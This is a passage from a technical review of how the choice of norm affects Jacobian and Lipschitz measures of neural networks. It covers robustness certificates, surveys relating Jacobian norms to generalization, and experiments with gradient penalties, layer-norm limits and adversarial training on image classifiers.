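Jordan and Dimakis avoid the looseness introduced by the output norm by bounding the difference between two scores directly. For each rival class j, they divide the margin of class i over j by the Lipschitz constant of f_i − f_j, and the radius is the smallest of these ratios. For the matrix J with rows (3, 4) and (4, −3), the difference has gradient (−1, 7) and an ℓ∞ constant of 8. With a margin of 2, this gives the true ℓ∞ radius of 0.25, compared with 0.143 from the general formula.

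With many classes, this requires a separate constant for every rival class. Jordan and Dimakis therefore tried an output norm that covers all rivals at once, on networks with 100 classes. Using this norm was about 15 times as fast as calculating the constants separately, but it gave a constant of 350 instead of 72. They describe this as a looser bound, but a direct search over the rival classes also gave 350, and their formula for the slower method takes the smallest of the separate constants. The gap therefore seems to reflect real differences between rival classes, which a single constant cannot represent.

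Converting a certificate from one input norm to another usually costs much more. Suppose a certificate for a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values by t has ℓ2 size 55.4t, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is only

$$\frac{36/255}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx \frac{0.65}{255} .$$

Image files store colour values in steps of 1/255, which is larger than this ℓ∞ radius, so the converted certificate covers no stored image other than the input itself. The original certificate covers every image that differs from the input by a single step in up to 1,296 values.

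The network may be more robust in ℓ∞ than the conversion suggests. Suppose an input to a linear classifier is exactly 36/255 from the decision boundary in ℓ2. Its ℓ∞ distance is 36/255 divided by the ratio of the gradient's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm. If the gradient has a single nonzero entry, the ℓ∞ distance is the full 36/255. If the gradient's entries look like Gaussian noise, the ratio is about 44 and the distance is 0.82/255, hardly better than the guarantee.

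An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, because an ℓ2 perturbation can put all of its change into one colour value. The certificate covers a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 443/255 only if the change is spread evenly over the whole image.

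## Surveys of trained networks: do the correlations depend on the metric?

Researchers test whether a small Jacobian goes with good generalization by training many networks and comparing them. Most of these surveys use the spectral or Frobenius norm, so they do not directly show whether a correlation would change under ℓ1 or ℓ∞. But they differ in other parts of the metric: whether they use logits or softmax probabilities, average over images or take the maximum, and measure the generalization gap in accuracy or loss.

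### Thousands of fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They chose each network's settings at random from widths of 1 to 65,536 units, depths of 2 to 65 layers, five activation functions, five optimizers, several sizes of initial weights, and true or random labels. They then kept only the networks that fitted their training data, so that a poor fit could not explain differences in test performance. This left 2,160 networks with 100 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 with at least 99.9 percent on CIFAR-100. In a smaller experiment, they varied width, depth and activation function, and added two easier datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

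Their measure is the Frobenius norm of the softmax Jacobian, averaged over the test images. The generalization gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, which equals the test error when training accuracy is 100%.

On all four datasets, networks with a larger mean norm had a larger gap. Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. The norm and the gap were both larger with random labels, without data augmentation, with a saturating activation function instead of ReLU, and with full-batch training, which uses every training image at each step. The number of parameters was a misleading guide to generalization, because the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

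Novak and colleagues cropped the images to 24 by 24 pixels, which leaves 1,728 inputs, and rescaled each image to have mean 0 and variance 1, so every image lies on a sphere of radius √1728 ≈ 42. The scale factor differs from image to image, so converting a Jacobian back to pixel units means dividing it by that image's original standard deviation (and removing the directions that only change brightness or contrast). An average in pixel units would therefore give more weight to low-contrast images, and it could rank two networks differently if one of them is especially sensitive on such images.

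### Logits, probabilities and confidence

Novak and colleagues report in a footnote, without showing data, that the softmax Jacobian predicts test performance better than the logit Jacobian. This finding means that the strength of the best-known correlation in this field depends on the choice of output.

This is likely because the logits of these networks had very different scales. The networks have no bias terms, so multiplying every weight of an L-layer ReLU network by c multiplies its logits by cᴸ. The initial weights ranged from half to eight times the standard size, so the logit Jacobians of two five-layer ReLU networks could initially differ by a factor of 16⁵, or about a million. Training may not remove this difference, since the scale of the logits does not affect the predictions.

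The logit Jacobian of such a network also cannot be small if its logits are large. Doubling the input doubles the logits, and more generally f(cx) = c f(x) for every positive c. Differentiating with respect to c gives J(x)x = f(x), and so

$$\|J(x)\|_{2\to2} \ge \frac{\|f(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

With inputs of length 42, logits of length 420 force the spectral norm to be at least 10, however well the network generalizes.

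Taking probabilities as the output brings in confidence instead. Let p_j be the probability of class j, and y the correct class. The gradient of the correct class's probability is

$$\nabla p_y = p_y\Big[(1-p_y)\nabla f_y - \sum_{j\ne y} p_j \nabla f_j\Big].$$

Novak and colleagues replace the squared length of the bracket with the sum of the squared lengths of its terms, and assume that every logit gradient has about the same squared length M. If the wrong classes also share the remaining probability equally, the norm of the whole Jacobian for n classes is

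$$\|J\|_F \approx \frac{\sqrt M}{n-1}\,(1-p_y)\sqrt{n^2p_y^2+n-2}.$$

The cross-entropy loss for an image is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class, so the formula relates the Jacobian norm to the loss. With ten classes, the norm is 0.011√M when p_y is 0.99, 0.10√M when it is 0.9 and 0.32√M when it is 0.5.

The first step drops the cross terms, which are the inner products between the gradients of different logits. This is exact only if the gradients are perpendicular. If every pair of gradients has the same inner product, the formula keeps the same form and only M needs adjusting, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

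The cross terms matter more when two classes have similar probabilities. If an image has probability one half for each of two classes, the exact gradient is a quarter of the difference between the two logit gradients. Its length is 0.5√M if the logit gradients point in opposite directions, 0.35√M if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are equal. Novak and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds for this length, which here are 0.35√M and 0.26√M, so either bound can fail. In their test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the measured norms still followed the loss closely.

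If M is the same everywhere, differences in the softmax norm come entirely from confidence. Suppose two ten-class networks have the same M. Each gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on some test images and gives every class a probability of 0.1 on the rest, which are 40 percent of the images for the first network and 50 percent for the second. If accuracy on those remaining images is at chance, the test errors are about 36 and 45 percent, and the mean softmax norms are 0.127√M and 0.156√M. The norm predicts the error even though the logits of the two networks are equally sensitive.

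Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the spectral norm of the logit Jacobian. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this norm and the loss at individual images was only 0.03. Such a low correlation would be expected if the relation that Novak and colleagues found at individual images came from the softmax, but the comparison is imperfect because the architectures differ and a linear correlation can miss a curved relation.

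The relation is also curved in the softmax case. Some misclassified images had softmax norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, as happens when a network assigns high probability to the wrong class. The images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified.

Confidence is probably not the whole explanation, however. Novak and colleagues also counted how often units switch between their linear pieces as a test image shifts sideways. The softmax does not affect this count, which still rose with the gap when they compared labels, augmentation and activation functions, but not optimizers. The count was of little use across networks of different sizes, because a network with more units has more switches to count.

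A more direct control would be to compare networks that are equally confident on the test images, or to check whether mean confidence alone predicts the gap as well as the Jacobian norm does. The survey includes neither comparison.

### When the gap is a difference in loss

MacDonald and colleagues define the generalization gap as the absolute difference between training loss and test loss. They measure the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over 1,000 or 2,000 random training images. Their reason for using the maximum is a theorem about functions f that agree with a target function f* on all N training inputs. With probability at least 1 − ε,

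$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f^*(x)\|_2 \le \delta\Big(L^* + \max_i\big(\|J(x_i)\|_{2\to2} + V_i\big)\Big).$$

Here every possible input lies within a distance δ of a training input, L* is the Lipschitz constant of the target, and V_i again measures how much the Jacobian varies within δ of x_i. The proof starts from the training input nearest to x, where f and f* agree. Moving to x changes each function by at most δ times its steepest slope. The straight path to x stays within δ of the training input, so the argument for f does not need the convexity required by the theorem on minimum steepness.

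Multiplying all inputs by a constant leaves this bound unchanged, because δ grows and the slopes shrink by the same factor. But the bound improves very slowly with more data. Apart from a logarithmic factor, δ shrinks like N^(−1/k), where k is the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. If k is 20, halving δ takes about a million times as many images. MacDonald and colleagues do not calculate the bound for any network, so the support for their measure comes from experiments.

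The experiments covered ResNet18 and VGG11, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different learning rates, batch sizes and kinds of regularization. Overall, the Jacobian norm followed the generalization gap more closely than the sharpness of the loss did. For example, ResNet18 trained without weight decay ended with almost no sharpness but a relatively large Jacobian norm and generalization gap.

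Batch size produced an exception at the highest learning rate, 0.1, where larger batches gave ResNet18 a smaller Jacobian norm but a larger gap. This happened on both datasets, but not with VGG11. MacDonald and colleagues suggest that the Jacobian varied more around the training images in these runs, so the sampled images missed the steepest places. That would make V_i large, which would be consistent with the theorem, but they did not measure V_i.

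Differences in average training confidence probably don't explain the exception. In the batch-size experiments, training stopped once the training loss fell below 0.01 on CIFAR-10 or 0.02 on CIFAR-100, so all the networks fitted their training images about equally well. The maximum norm could still depend on a few images that a network classified with low confidence.

The choice of output matters even more here than in the survey of fully connected networks, because the gap now depends on the scale of the logits. For example, the earlier network whose single logit has slope 1 and is always 2 or −2 might misclassify 10 percent of the test images but no training images. Its loss is 0.13 on a correctly classified image and 2.13 on a misclassified one, so the loss gap is 10 percent of the difference, or 0.2. Multiplying the logit by 5 raises the loss gap and also changes the slopes.

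| | Original logit | Logit multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 10 points | 10 points |
| Loss gap | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Slope of the logit | 1 | 5 |
| Slope of the probability at training images | 0.105 | 0.00023 |

In a survey of networks that differed only in this way, the loss gap would correlate positively with the steepness of the logit and negatively with the steepness of the probability. The accuracy gap would not correlate with either.

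MacDonald and colleagues state that they used softmax probabilities in their label smoothing experiments, but they do not say whether they did so in the gap experiments. The result without weight decay is easier to understand if the outputs were logits, because the softmax Jacobian is normally small at the training images when the training loss is near zero, as in their long VGG11 run. A few uncertain images could still produce a large softmax Jacobian norm.

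One of their smaller experiments avoids both the choice of norm and the softmax. They fitted curves through eight points with networks that have one input and one output, so every norm gives the same value. With Gaussian activation functions, the smooth fits had an average Jacobian norm of 84, against 327 for the wiggly ones, but a higher average sharpness. The values varied a lot over the ten trials, and the experiment concerns smoothness rather than test error.

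### Maximum, mean and layer product

Khromov and Singh recorded three measures for the same networks: the maximum and mean spectral norm over the training images, and the layer-product bound. All three use the logits and the ℓ2 norm, so any difference between them comes from how they summarize the network.

Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 larger ones. As width increased, all three measures rose until the networks had about as many parameters as there were training images, and then fell. The test loss followed the same pattern, which researchers call double descent. Similar patterns appeared with fully connected networks and vision transformers, although a transformer has no finite layer-product bound.

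They also offer a partial explanation. With a squared-error loss, part of the test loss comes from variance between networks that start from different random weights. They bound this variance by a multiple of the squared Lipschitz constants times the mean squared length of the inputs, plus a constant, so steeper networks can vary more. Multiplying the inputs by a constant does not change that product. In the sweep where they measured the variance, it accounted for most of the double-descent shape, but the bound was much larger than the variance.

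The three measures changed differently with depth. The next table shows how each one changed between two and five hidden layers in fully connected networks with 64 units per layer, calculated from the power laws that Khromov and Singh fitted. The data were MNIST1D, a small synthetic dataset with 40 input features.

| | Mean norm | Maximum norm | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | multiplied by 0.07 | multiplied by 0.10 | multiplied by 1.3 |
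| After training | multiplied by 3.0 | multiplied by 6.4 | multiplied by 21 |

Before training, the deeper network is more sensitive according to the layer product but much less sensitive according to the two measured norms. After training, all three measures put the networks in the same order, but the size of the difference depends on the measure.

On a large network, ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the layer product was about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest norm measured at 200,000 training images. According to the fitted curves, the layer product rose about twentyfold between epochs 60 and 90, while the maximum norm rose by about 22 percent.

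Even with a gap of that size, the maximum over images could be too low, since the images might miss steep regions. Khromov and Singh looked for such regions in a ResNet18 by averaging pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest norms. The norms at the averaged images were higher, but by less than a factor of 2. The search covers only a small part of the input space, but it suggests that the maximum describes the network near its data far better than the layer product does.

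Layer products also predict generalization poorly in surveys of many networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 measures. A bound based on the product of the spectral norms correlated strongly with the generalization gap in the wrong direction, so networks with larger products tended to have smaller gaps. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked at the worst case over changes in training settings instead of the average, and every measure they tested failed under at least some changes. However, the layer product can be far from the Jacobian norm, so its failure is little evidence about how the Jacobian norm would perform.

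Unlike the mean, the maximum norm grows with the number of images. For a ResNet18 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found an average maximum of 220 over random sets of 50,000 training images, 262 over sets of 400,000, and about 279 over the full training set. A ranking by maximum norm is therefore fair only if every network is evaluated on the same number of images, and differences of 10 or 20 percent may come from sampling.

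A small norm can also mean that a network has learned very little. When Khromov and Singh shuffled a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the maximum norm first rose because the networks had to fit noise, then fell once there was too much noise to fit. A network that gives the same answer for every image has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and a generalization gap near 0, but a high test error. The gap and the test error can therefore correlate differently with the norm unless a survey, like that of Novak and colleagues, includes only networks that fit their training data.

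### An effective rank that ignores overall scale

Since overall scale causes so many of these problems, one option is a measure that does not depend on it. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, use the effective rank of the Jacobian, which they define in terms of its singular values σ_i as

$$\mathrm{JER} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

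The effective rank is 4 if four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 if only one is nonzero. Multiplying all inputs or all outputs by a constant doesn't change it, but rescaling some inputs more than others can.

The effective rank is the square of the ratio of the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) to the Frobenius norm. The study therefore tests whether a ratio of norms, rather than a single norm, predicts anything about a network.

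Chung and Kim measured 26 pretrained vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of features. They compared these measurements with accuracy on a matching task rather than with a generalization gap. Given a picture of simple shapes, they used the encoder's features to pick which of four pictures had the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours. The effective rank had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy. Common measures of how evenly an encoder spreads its features had correlations of about 0.1 or less.

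Much of that correlation comes from Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV, three ResNet-50 encoders that have the three highest effective ranks and the three highest accuracies. Across the other 23 encoders, the correlation falls to about 0.46. Only five of the 26 encoders scored above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so many of the differences are between encoders that failed the task.

Architecture alone does not explain the pattern. When the networks had random weights, effective rank was unrelated to task accuracy (a correlation of −0.16). But the random networks' effective rank averaged 30.9, and the estimate used 32 directions, so it could not go above 32 and could have missed larger differences between the networks. In a separate test on 13 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, effective rank correlated at 0.69 with accuracy at choosing the right caption for a photograph.

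The result also depends on which inputs are used to measure the Jacobian. With images of random noise instead of photographs, the correlation with the matching task fell from 0.69 to 0.62, and the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the encoders, fell from 0.60 to 0.38.

The ratio of nuclear to Frobenius norm is related to the outcome here, so switching between the two norms would do more than add noise. But the effective ranks run from 14.1 to 29.9, so the ratio varies by a factor of only about 1.5. Switching could reorder encoders with similar norms, but is unlikely to reorder those whose norms differ several times over.

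### Would another norm change the results?

The four surveys that measure Jacobians used the following metrics.

| Study | Output | Measure | Over images | Input scaling | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak and colleagues | softmax | Frobenius norm | mean, test set | each image to mean 0 and variance 1 | accuracy gap | larger norm, larger gap |
| MacDonald and colleagues | softmax in some experiments, not stated for the gap | spectral norm | maximum, training sample | per channel where stated | loss gap | larger norm, larger gap, with a reversal for large batches |
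| Khromov and Singh | logits | spectral norm | maximum and mean, training set | per channel for ImageNet | test loss | both peak at a similar width |
| Chung and Kim | encoder features | effective rank | mean, photographs | per channel | matching accuracy | higher rank, higher accuracy |

The norm-ratio test shows which of these results could change. Khromov and Singh list the maximum spectral norms of six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each from a single training run:

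| Width | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

With ten logits, the Frobenius norm is between 1 and 3.2 times the spectral norm at every image, so the same bounds hold for their maxima over images. The networks of width 7 and 10 have maximum spectral norms at least 3.7 times those of the other four, so the peak would certainly remain under the Frobenius norm. The order of the other four could change, since their maximum spectral norms differ by a factor of at most 1.6.

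Similar reasoning applies to correlations. The natural logs of the six norms have a standard deviation of 0.79. The log of the norm ratio lies between 0 and 1.15, so its standard deviation is at most half the range, 0.58. If the log norm's correlation with an outcome across these six networks is stronger than 0.58/0.79 ≈ 0.73, it must keep its sign when the norm is switched to Frobenius.

In the survey by Novak and colleagues, the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm on CIFAR-10 is between 1 and 3 because the survey uses softmax probabilities. If the standard deviation of the norms is at least a factor of 2.2, a correlation of 0.7 with the log norm could not change sign under the spectral norm. A spread of this size seems likely because the networks differ so much in width, depth and initial weights. On CIFAR-100, where the ratio can reach about 10, ruling out a sign change would require a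 spread of about a factor of 5.

There is no such guarantee for ℓ∞ perturbations. The safe gap between the spectral and ∞→∞ norms on CIFAR-10 is a factor of 175, while the six norms in the table span only a factor of 7. A reversal would still require the gradients to differ greatly in shape. For the network of width 20 to overtake the one of width 10, its ratio of ∞→∞ norm to spectral norm would have to be 4.4 times as large. If each gradient resembles random noise on the input coordinates it covers, it would have to cover about 19 times as many. For the network of width 40 to overtake the one of width 20, 2.6 times as many would be enough. The peak would therefore probably stay where it is, but the order of the wider networks could change.

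Switching from the mean to the maximum can change the measured value much more than switching from the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm. Over 10,000 test images, the maximum can be anywhere from 1 to 10,000 times the mean. In the depth experiment, this ratio roughly doubled from two to five hidden layers.

Studies of robustness have more reason to use ℓ∞ when the attacks are also measured in ℓ∞. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched around each image for the perturbation with the largest ratio of output change, measured in ℓ1, to perturbation size, measured in ℓ∞. Training methods that gave smaller ratios mostly gave higher accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, although beyond a certain point reducing the ratio further did not help. They did not test whether an ℓ2 estimate would have ranked the methods differently.

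None of the four Jacobian surveys compares ℓ1 or ℓ∞ operator norms with the ℓ2-based ones as predictors of generalization. None tries the covariance-weighted norm or reports both logit and softmax results for the same networks and the same gap. They also don't divide each network's logit Jacobian by its typical margin, which would remove the effect of logit scale.

For small images, all of these comparisons would take little compute if the trained networks still exist. Ten backward passes give the full Jacobian of a ten-class network at one image, and every norm discussed here can be calculated from that matrix. The comparisons would take more compute on ImageNet, where Khromov and Singh estimate that measuring the Jacobian at every training image takes almost as much compute as training a ResNet50 from scratch.

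## Training experiments that change the penalized norm

A training experiment can hold the architecture, data and optimizer fixed and change only the penalized norm, whereas the networks in a survey differ in many ways at once. Such an experiment is most informative about the choice of norm when the test uses a different norm from the penalty, for example when a network trained with a penalty meant for ℓ2 attacks is tested against ℓ∞ attacks. Researchers have tried this with penalties on the gradient of the loss, on the weights of each layer and on the input-output Jacobian, and the results differ.

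### Penalties on the gradient of the loss

A small attack raises the loss by its size times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this to match each kind of attack with a penalty. Suppose training minimizes the average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on the image after an attack of ℓp size ε. To first order, that average equals

$$\mathcal L + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\partial_x \mathcal L\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

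Training on ℓ∞ attacks therefore amounts to an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, and training on ℓ2 attacks to an ℓ2 penalty.

They trained networks with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using a gradient penalty, one-step attacks in either norm, or projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD here takes seven small steps and moves the image back inside the allowed ball after each one. They repeated each method at many strengths and measured each network's vulnerability, the share of images whose predicted class an attack can change. The main tests used ℓ∞ attacks of 0.5 percent of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255.

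Networks with the same average ℓ1 gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, however they had been trained. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties also gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The curves kept their shape when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues switched to an ℓ2 limit and to DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction. So the penalty for ℓ2 attacks also protected against ℓ∞ attacks, and vice versa.

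The average ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient norms of these networks lay almost on a straight line, with the same slope for every training method. Because the ratio of the two norms was nearly constant, changing the norm could hardly change the networks' ranking.

The ℓ1 penalty evidently didn't push the convolutional networks to concentrate their gradients on a few pixels, although it could have. In the earlier example of two small networks, an ℓ1 penalty is smaller for A, with gradient (2, 0, 0, 0), and an ℓ2 penalty is smaller for B, with gradient (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

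The ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties agree only after their weights are calibrated. For equal change per pixel, the ℓ2 attack must be √3072 ≈ 55 times as large as the ℓ∞ attack, so the ℓ2 penalty needs 55 times the weight of the ℓ1 penalty. If the gradient's entries look like Gaussian noise, its ℓ1 norm is about 44 times its ℓ2 norm, and the calibrated penalties differ by a factor of only 1.25. This fits the nearly overlapping curves that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got by plotting their results against calibrated strength.

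They did not test ℓ1 attacks, which exploit only the largest entry of the gradient and are the most likely exception. The slope also changed with image size. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, the ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 norm did not scale simply as √d. Comparisons across image sizes could therefore still depend on the norm.

A further limit comes from using the loss as the output. If p_k is the probability of class k, f_k its logit and y the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

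$$\partial_x\mathcal L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,(\nabla f_k-\nabla f_y).$$

The loss gradient nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain of the correct class, even if the logits are steep. Rescaling the logits would therefore move a network off the curve without changing its vulnerability. The close relation held among networks with the same architecture and similar training, but it need not hold between networks whose logits have different scales.

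Confidence may also explain why gradient norms differ between training and test images. In the runs on enlarged images, the average ℓ1 gradient norm on the training images fell after about 50 epochs and stopped depending on image size. On the test images, it kept rising and scaled like √d. Strong PGD training removed most of that growth, but a network with small gradients at its training images may still have large gradients at new ones.

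### Limits on the norms of layers

Penalizing gradients requires extra backward passes. It is cheaper to control the weights, as Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, did by capping the norm of every layer at a limit λ. After each training step they replace each weight matrix W by

$$\frac{W}{\max\left(1,\ \|W\|_{p\to p}/\lambda\right)},$$

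which shrinks W if its norm exceeds λ and otherwise leaves it alone. The layer-product bound is then at most λ raised to the number of layers. That can still be a very large number: with λ = 4, the value they chose for one of their ℓ2 networks, 19 layers would allow a constant of about 270 billion.

The first experiment fitted a curve with one input and one output, a slow sine wave with a small fast ripple on top. The Lipschitz constant of such a function is the same in every norm, but networks with the same λ fitted the curve differently under the three norms, most visibly at λ = 2. The limits apply to hidden layers with 1,000 units, where the norms differ, so each limit permits different weights. The ℓ2 limit could also be slightly exceeded, because a quick estimate of the spectral norm comes out too low. The choice of norm can thus affect training even when it doesn't affect the Lipschitz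 constant of the trained function.

Gouk and colleagues report test accuracy on images but run no attacks. The table leaves out their results with dropout, another regularization method. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. The wide residual networks all use batch normalization.

| Dataset | Network | No limit | ℓ1 limit | ℓ2 limit | ℓ∞ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
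| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 88.39% | 88.94% | 88.98% | 88.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG with batch normalization | 90.45% | 92.05% | 93.25% | 92.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | wide residual | 95.33% | 95.71% | 95.64% | 95.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG | 56.14% | 57.82% | 57.51% | 58.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG with batch normalization | 64.17% | 69.32% | 70.19% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | wide residual | 78.30% | 78.67% | 78.98% | 79.06% |
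| SVHN | VGG | 96.95% | 97.13% | 96.59% | 96.69% |
| SVHN | VGG with batch normalization | 96.90% | 97.97% | 98.03% | 97.91% |
| SVHN | wide residual | 97.92% | 98.06% | 97.88% | 97.94% |

The table gives only modest support to Gouk and colleagues' conclusion that ℓ2 was consistently the best norm for natural images. The ℓ2 limit is best in four of the nine rows, including all three for VGG with batch normalization, but in none of the rows for wide residual networks. The three norms never differ by more than 1.3 percentage points, and there are no error bars. Having a limit mattered more than which norm it used, at least for VGG with batch normalization on CIFAR-100, where every limit added between 4.8 and 6 points.

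The norm mattered more on tabular data. Gouk and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on ten datasets, with repeated cross-validation. Batch normalization combined with an ℓ∞ limit had the best average rank of all the combinations they tried, at 2.6. Batch normalization alone came second at 5.9, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

On one of these datasets, for vowel recognition, the ℓ∞ limit went from the lowest accuracy of the three to the highest when batch normalization was added. Its accuracy rose from 76.4 to 90.9 percent, while accuracy with the other two limits rose from about 80 to about 83 percent.

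Part of the difference may come from the ranges of λ searched, which were 2 to 20 for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and 5 to 50 for ℓ1. For a 100 by 100 matrix of Gaussian noise, the ∞→∞ norm is nearly five times the spectral norm, so the same λ is a much tighter limit in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2. The 1→1 norm is about as large as the ∞→∞ norm, but the ℓ1 search did not go below 5. The ℓ∞ networks could therefore have been under tighter limits than the others.

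### Layer norms and robustness

Liang and Huang trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 with the average 1→1 or ∞→∞ norm of the layers added to the loss, multiplied by a coefficient β between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². For comparison, they also trained with ordinary weight decay, using coefficients in the same range, and with a method that clips each layer's singular values at 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, under an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, because every network's robust accuracy was close to zero at 4/255.

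The table gives robust accuracy, first for the strongest setting of each method and then for the best of its four settings.

| Architecture | No penalty | Weight decay | Clipped singular values | ℓ1 penalty | ℓ∞ penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3%, 60.6% | 48.8%, 56.7% | 56.5%, 62.5% | 56.9%, 60.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2%, 40.9% | 35.2%, 43.2% | 24.5%, 38.3% | 20.0%, 38.9% |
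| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5%, 37.0% | 30.5%, 37.4% | 33.6%, 38.2% | 28.6%, 37.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 23.7%, 31.0% | 27.7%, 29.0% | 29.2%, 34.3% | 23.2%, 30.6% |

The strongest setting lowered robust accuracy in all 16 cases. It fell most for ResNet-18 under the ℓ∞ penalty, from 37.0 to 20.0 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 93.2 to 93.0 percent. Clipping singular values at 1.5 gave ResNet-18 its highest robust accuracy, 43.2 percent, and also raised its clean accuracy to 94.2 percent.

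Matching the penalized norm to the attack gave no visible advantage. The ∞→∞ norm matches ℓ∞ attacks, but the best ℓ1 setting beat the best ℓ∞ setting on three of the four architectures, and ℓ2-based clipping beat both on ResNet-18.

The smaller differences are probably not worth interpreting. For RegNetX-200MF, the ℓ1 penalty gave 28.1 percent at β = 10⁻⁴ and 34.3 percent at 10⁻⁵, a difference that looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the penalty. Picking the best of four settings also favours runs that did well by chance. A fall of 17 points is much less likely to be due to chance.

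Liang and Huang then trained the same architectures on attacked images, using three kinds of adversarial training. The resulting networks were much more robust than ordinary ones, but the ∞→∞ norms of their layers were about as large or larger, especially for ResNet-18 and SENet-18.

To explain this, they split the usual argument for small layer norms into three steps: large layer norms make the global Lipschitz constant large, a large global constant makes the local constants near the data large, and steep slopes near the data let an attacker change the prediction. The first step fails because layers can cancel each other. The second fails because a network can be steep only where there are no data, like the earlier network that was flat on two intervals and rose only in the gap between them. A steep rise there does not help an attacker whose perturbations are too small to reach it.

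Liang and Huang prove that if points of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, neural networks with perfect robust accuracy against attacks of size ε can have arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constants. Yang and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 meets this condition at the usual attack sizes. The theorem does not explain why strong penalties would do harm. Liang and Huang suggest that a penalized network stays accurate by being less flat near the data, but they did not measure its local Lipschitz constants.

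That missing measurement limits what the experiment can show about Lipschitz constants. The penalties covered convolutional and fully connected layers, but not batch normalization. In their standard forms, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNet normalize each channel right after a convolution, so halving all the weights of one filter can halve its contribution to the ∞→∞ norm while leaving the network's function essentially unchanged. A penalty could therefore reduce the layer norms while the Jacobian stayed the same or even grew. Gouk and colleagues prevent this by also limiting the scaling in batch normalization. The experiment is good evidence against using layer norms as a guide to robustness, but it doesn't show what a penalty on the Jacobian would do.

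### Adversarial training as a Jacobian penalty

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, both measured the Jacobian and penalized it. Their theorem links each choice of attack to one operator norm. If a ReLU network is linear throughout the ℓp ball of radius ε around x, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q = \varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p\to q}.$$

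An attacker who tries to move the logits as far as possible in ℓq is looking for the perturbation that defines the p→q norm, so training the network to resist that attacker amounts to penalizing that norm.

The equation above follows from the definition of the operator norm. The theorem also shows that the usual algorithms for the two problems take the same steps. Take the matrix J with rows (3, 4) and (4, −3), an ℓ∞ attacker and an ℓ2 distance between logits. Starting from the perturbation (1, 0.5), the attacker calculates the gradient of the output change, which points along JᵀJ(1, 0.5) = (25, 12.5). The best ℓ∞ step depends only on the signs of this gradient, so the next perturbation is (1, 1). It moves the output by (7, 1), whose length of 7.07 is the ∞→2 norm of J. The power method, which computes operator norms by multiplying repeatedly by J and Jᵀ, produces the same sequence of perturbations.

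The equivalence has several conditions:

- The whole ball must lie inside one linear piece of the network.
- The attacker's step size must go to infinity, so that each new perturbation depends only on the latest gradient.
- The attacker must maximize the ℓq distance between the clean and attacked logits, whereas most adversarial training maximizes the cross-entropy loss.
- Both p and q must be 1, 2 or ∞.

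The first condition is hard for ReLU networks to meet. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear up to about the size of the training attacks, so the theorem may hold approximately for them. Ordinary networks departed from linearity at much smaller distances.

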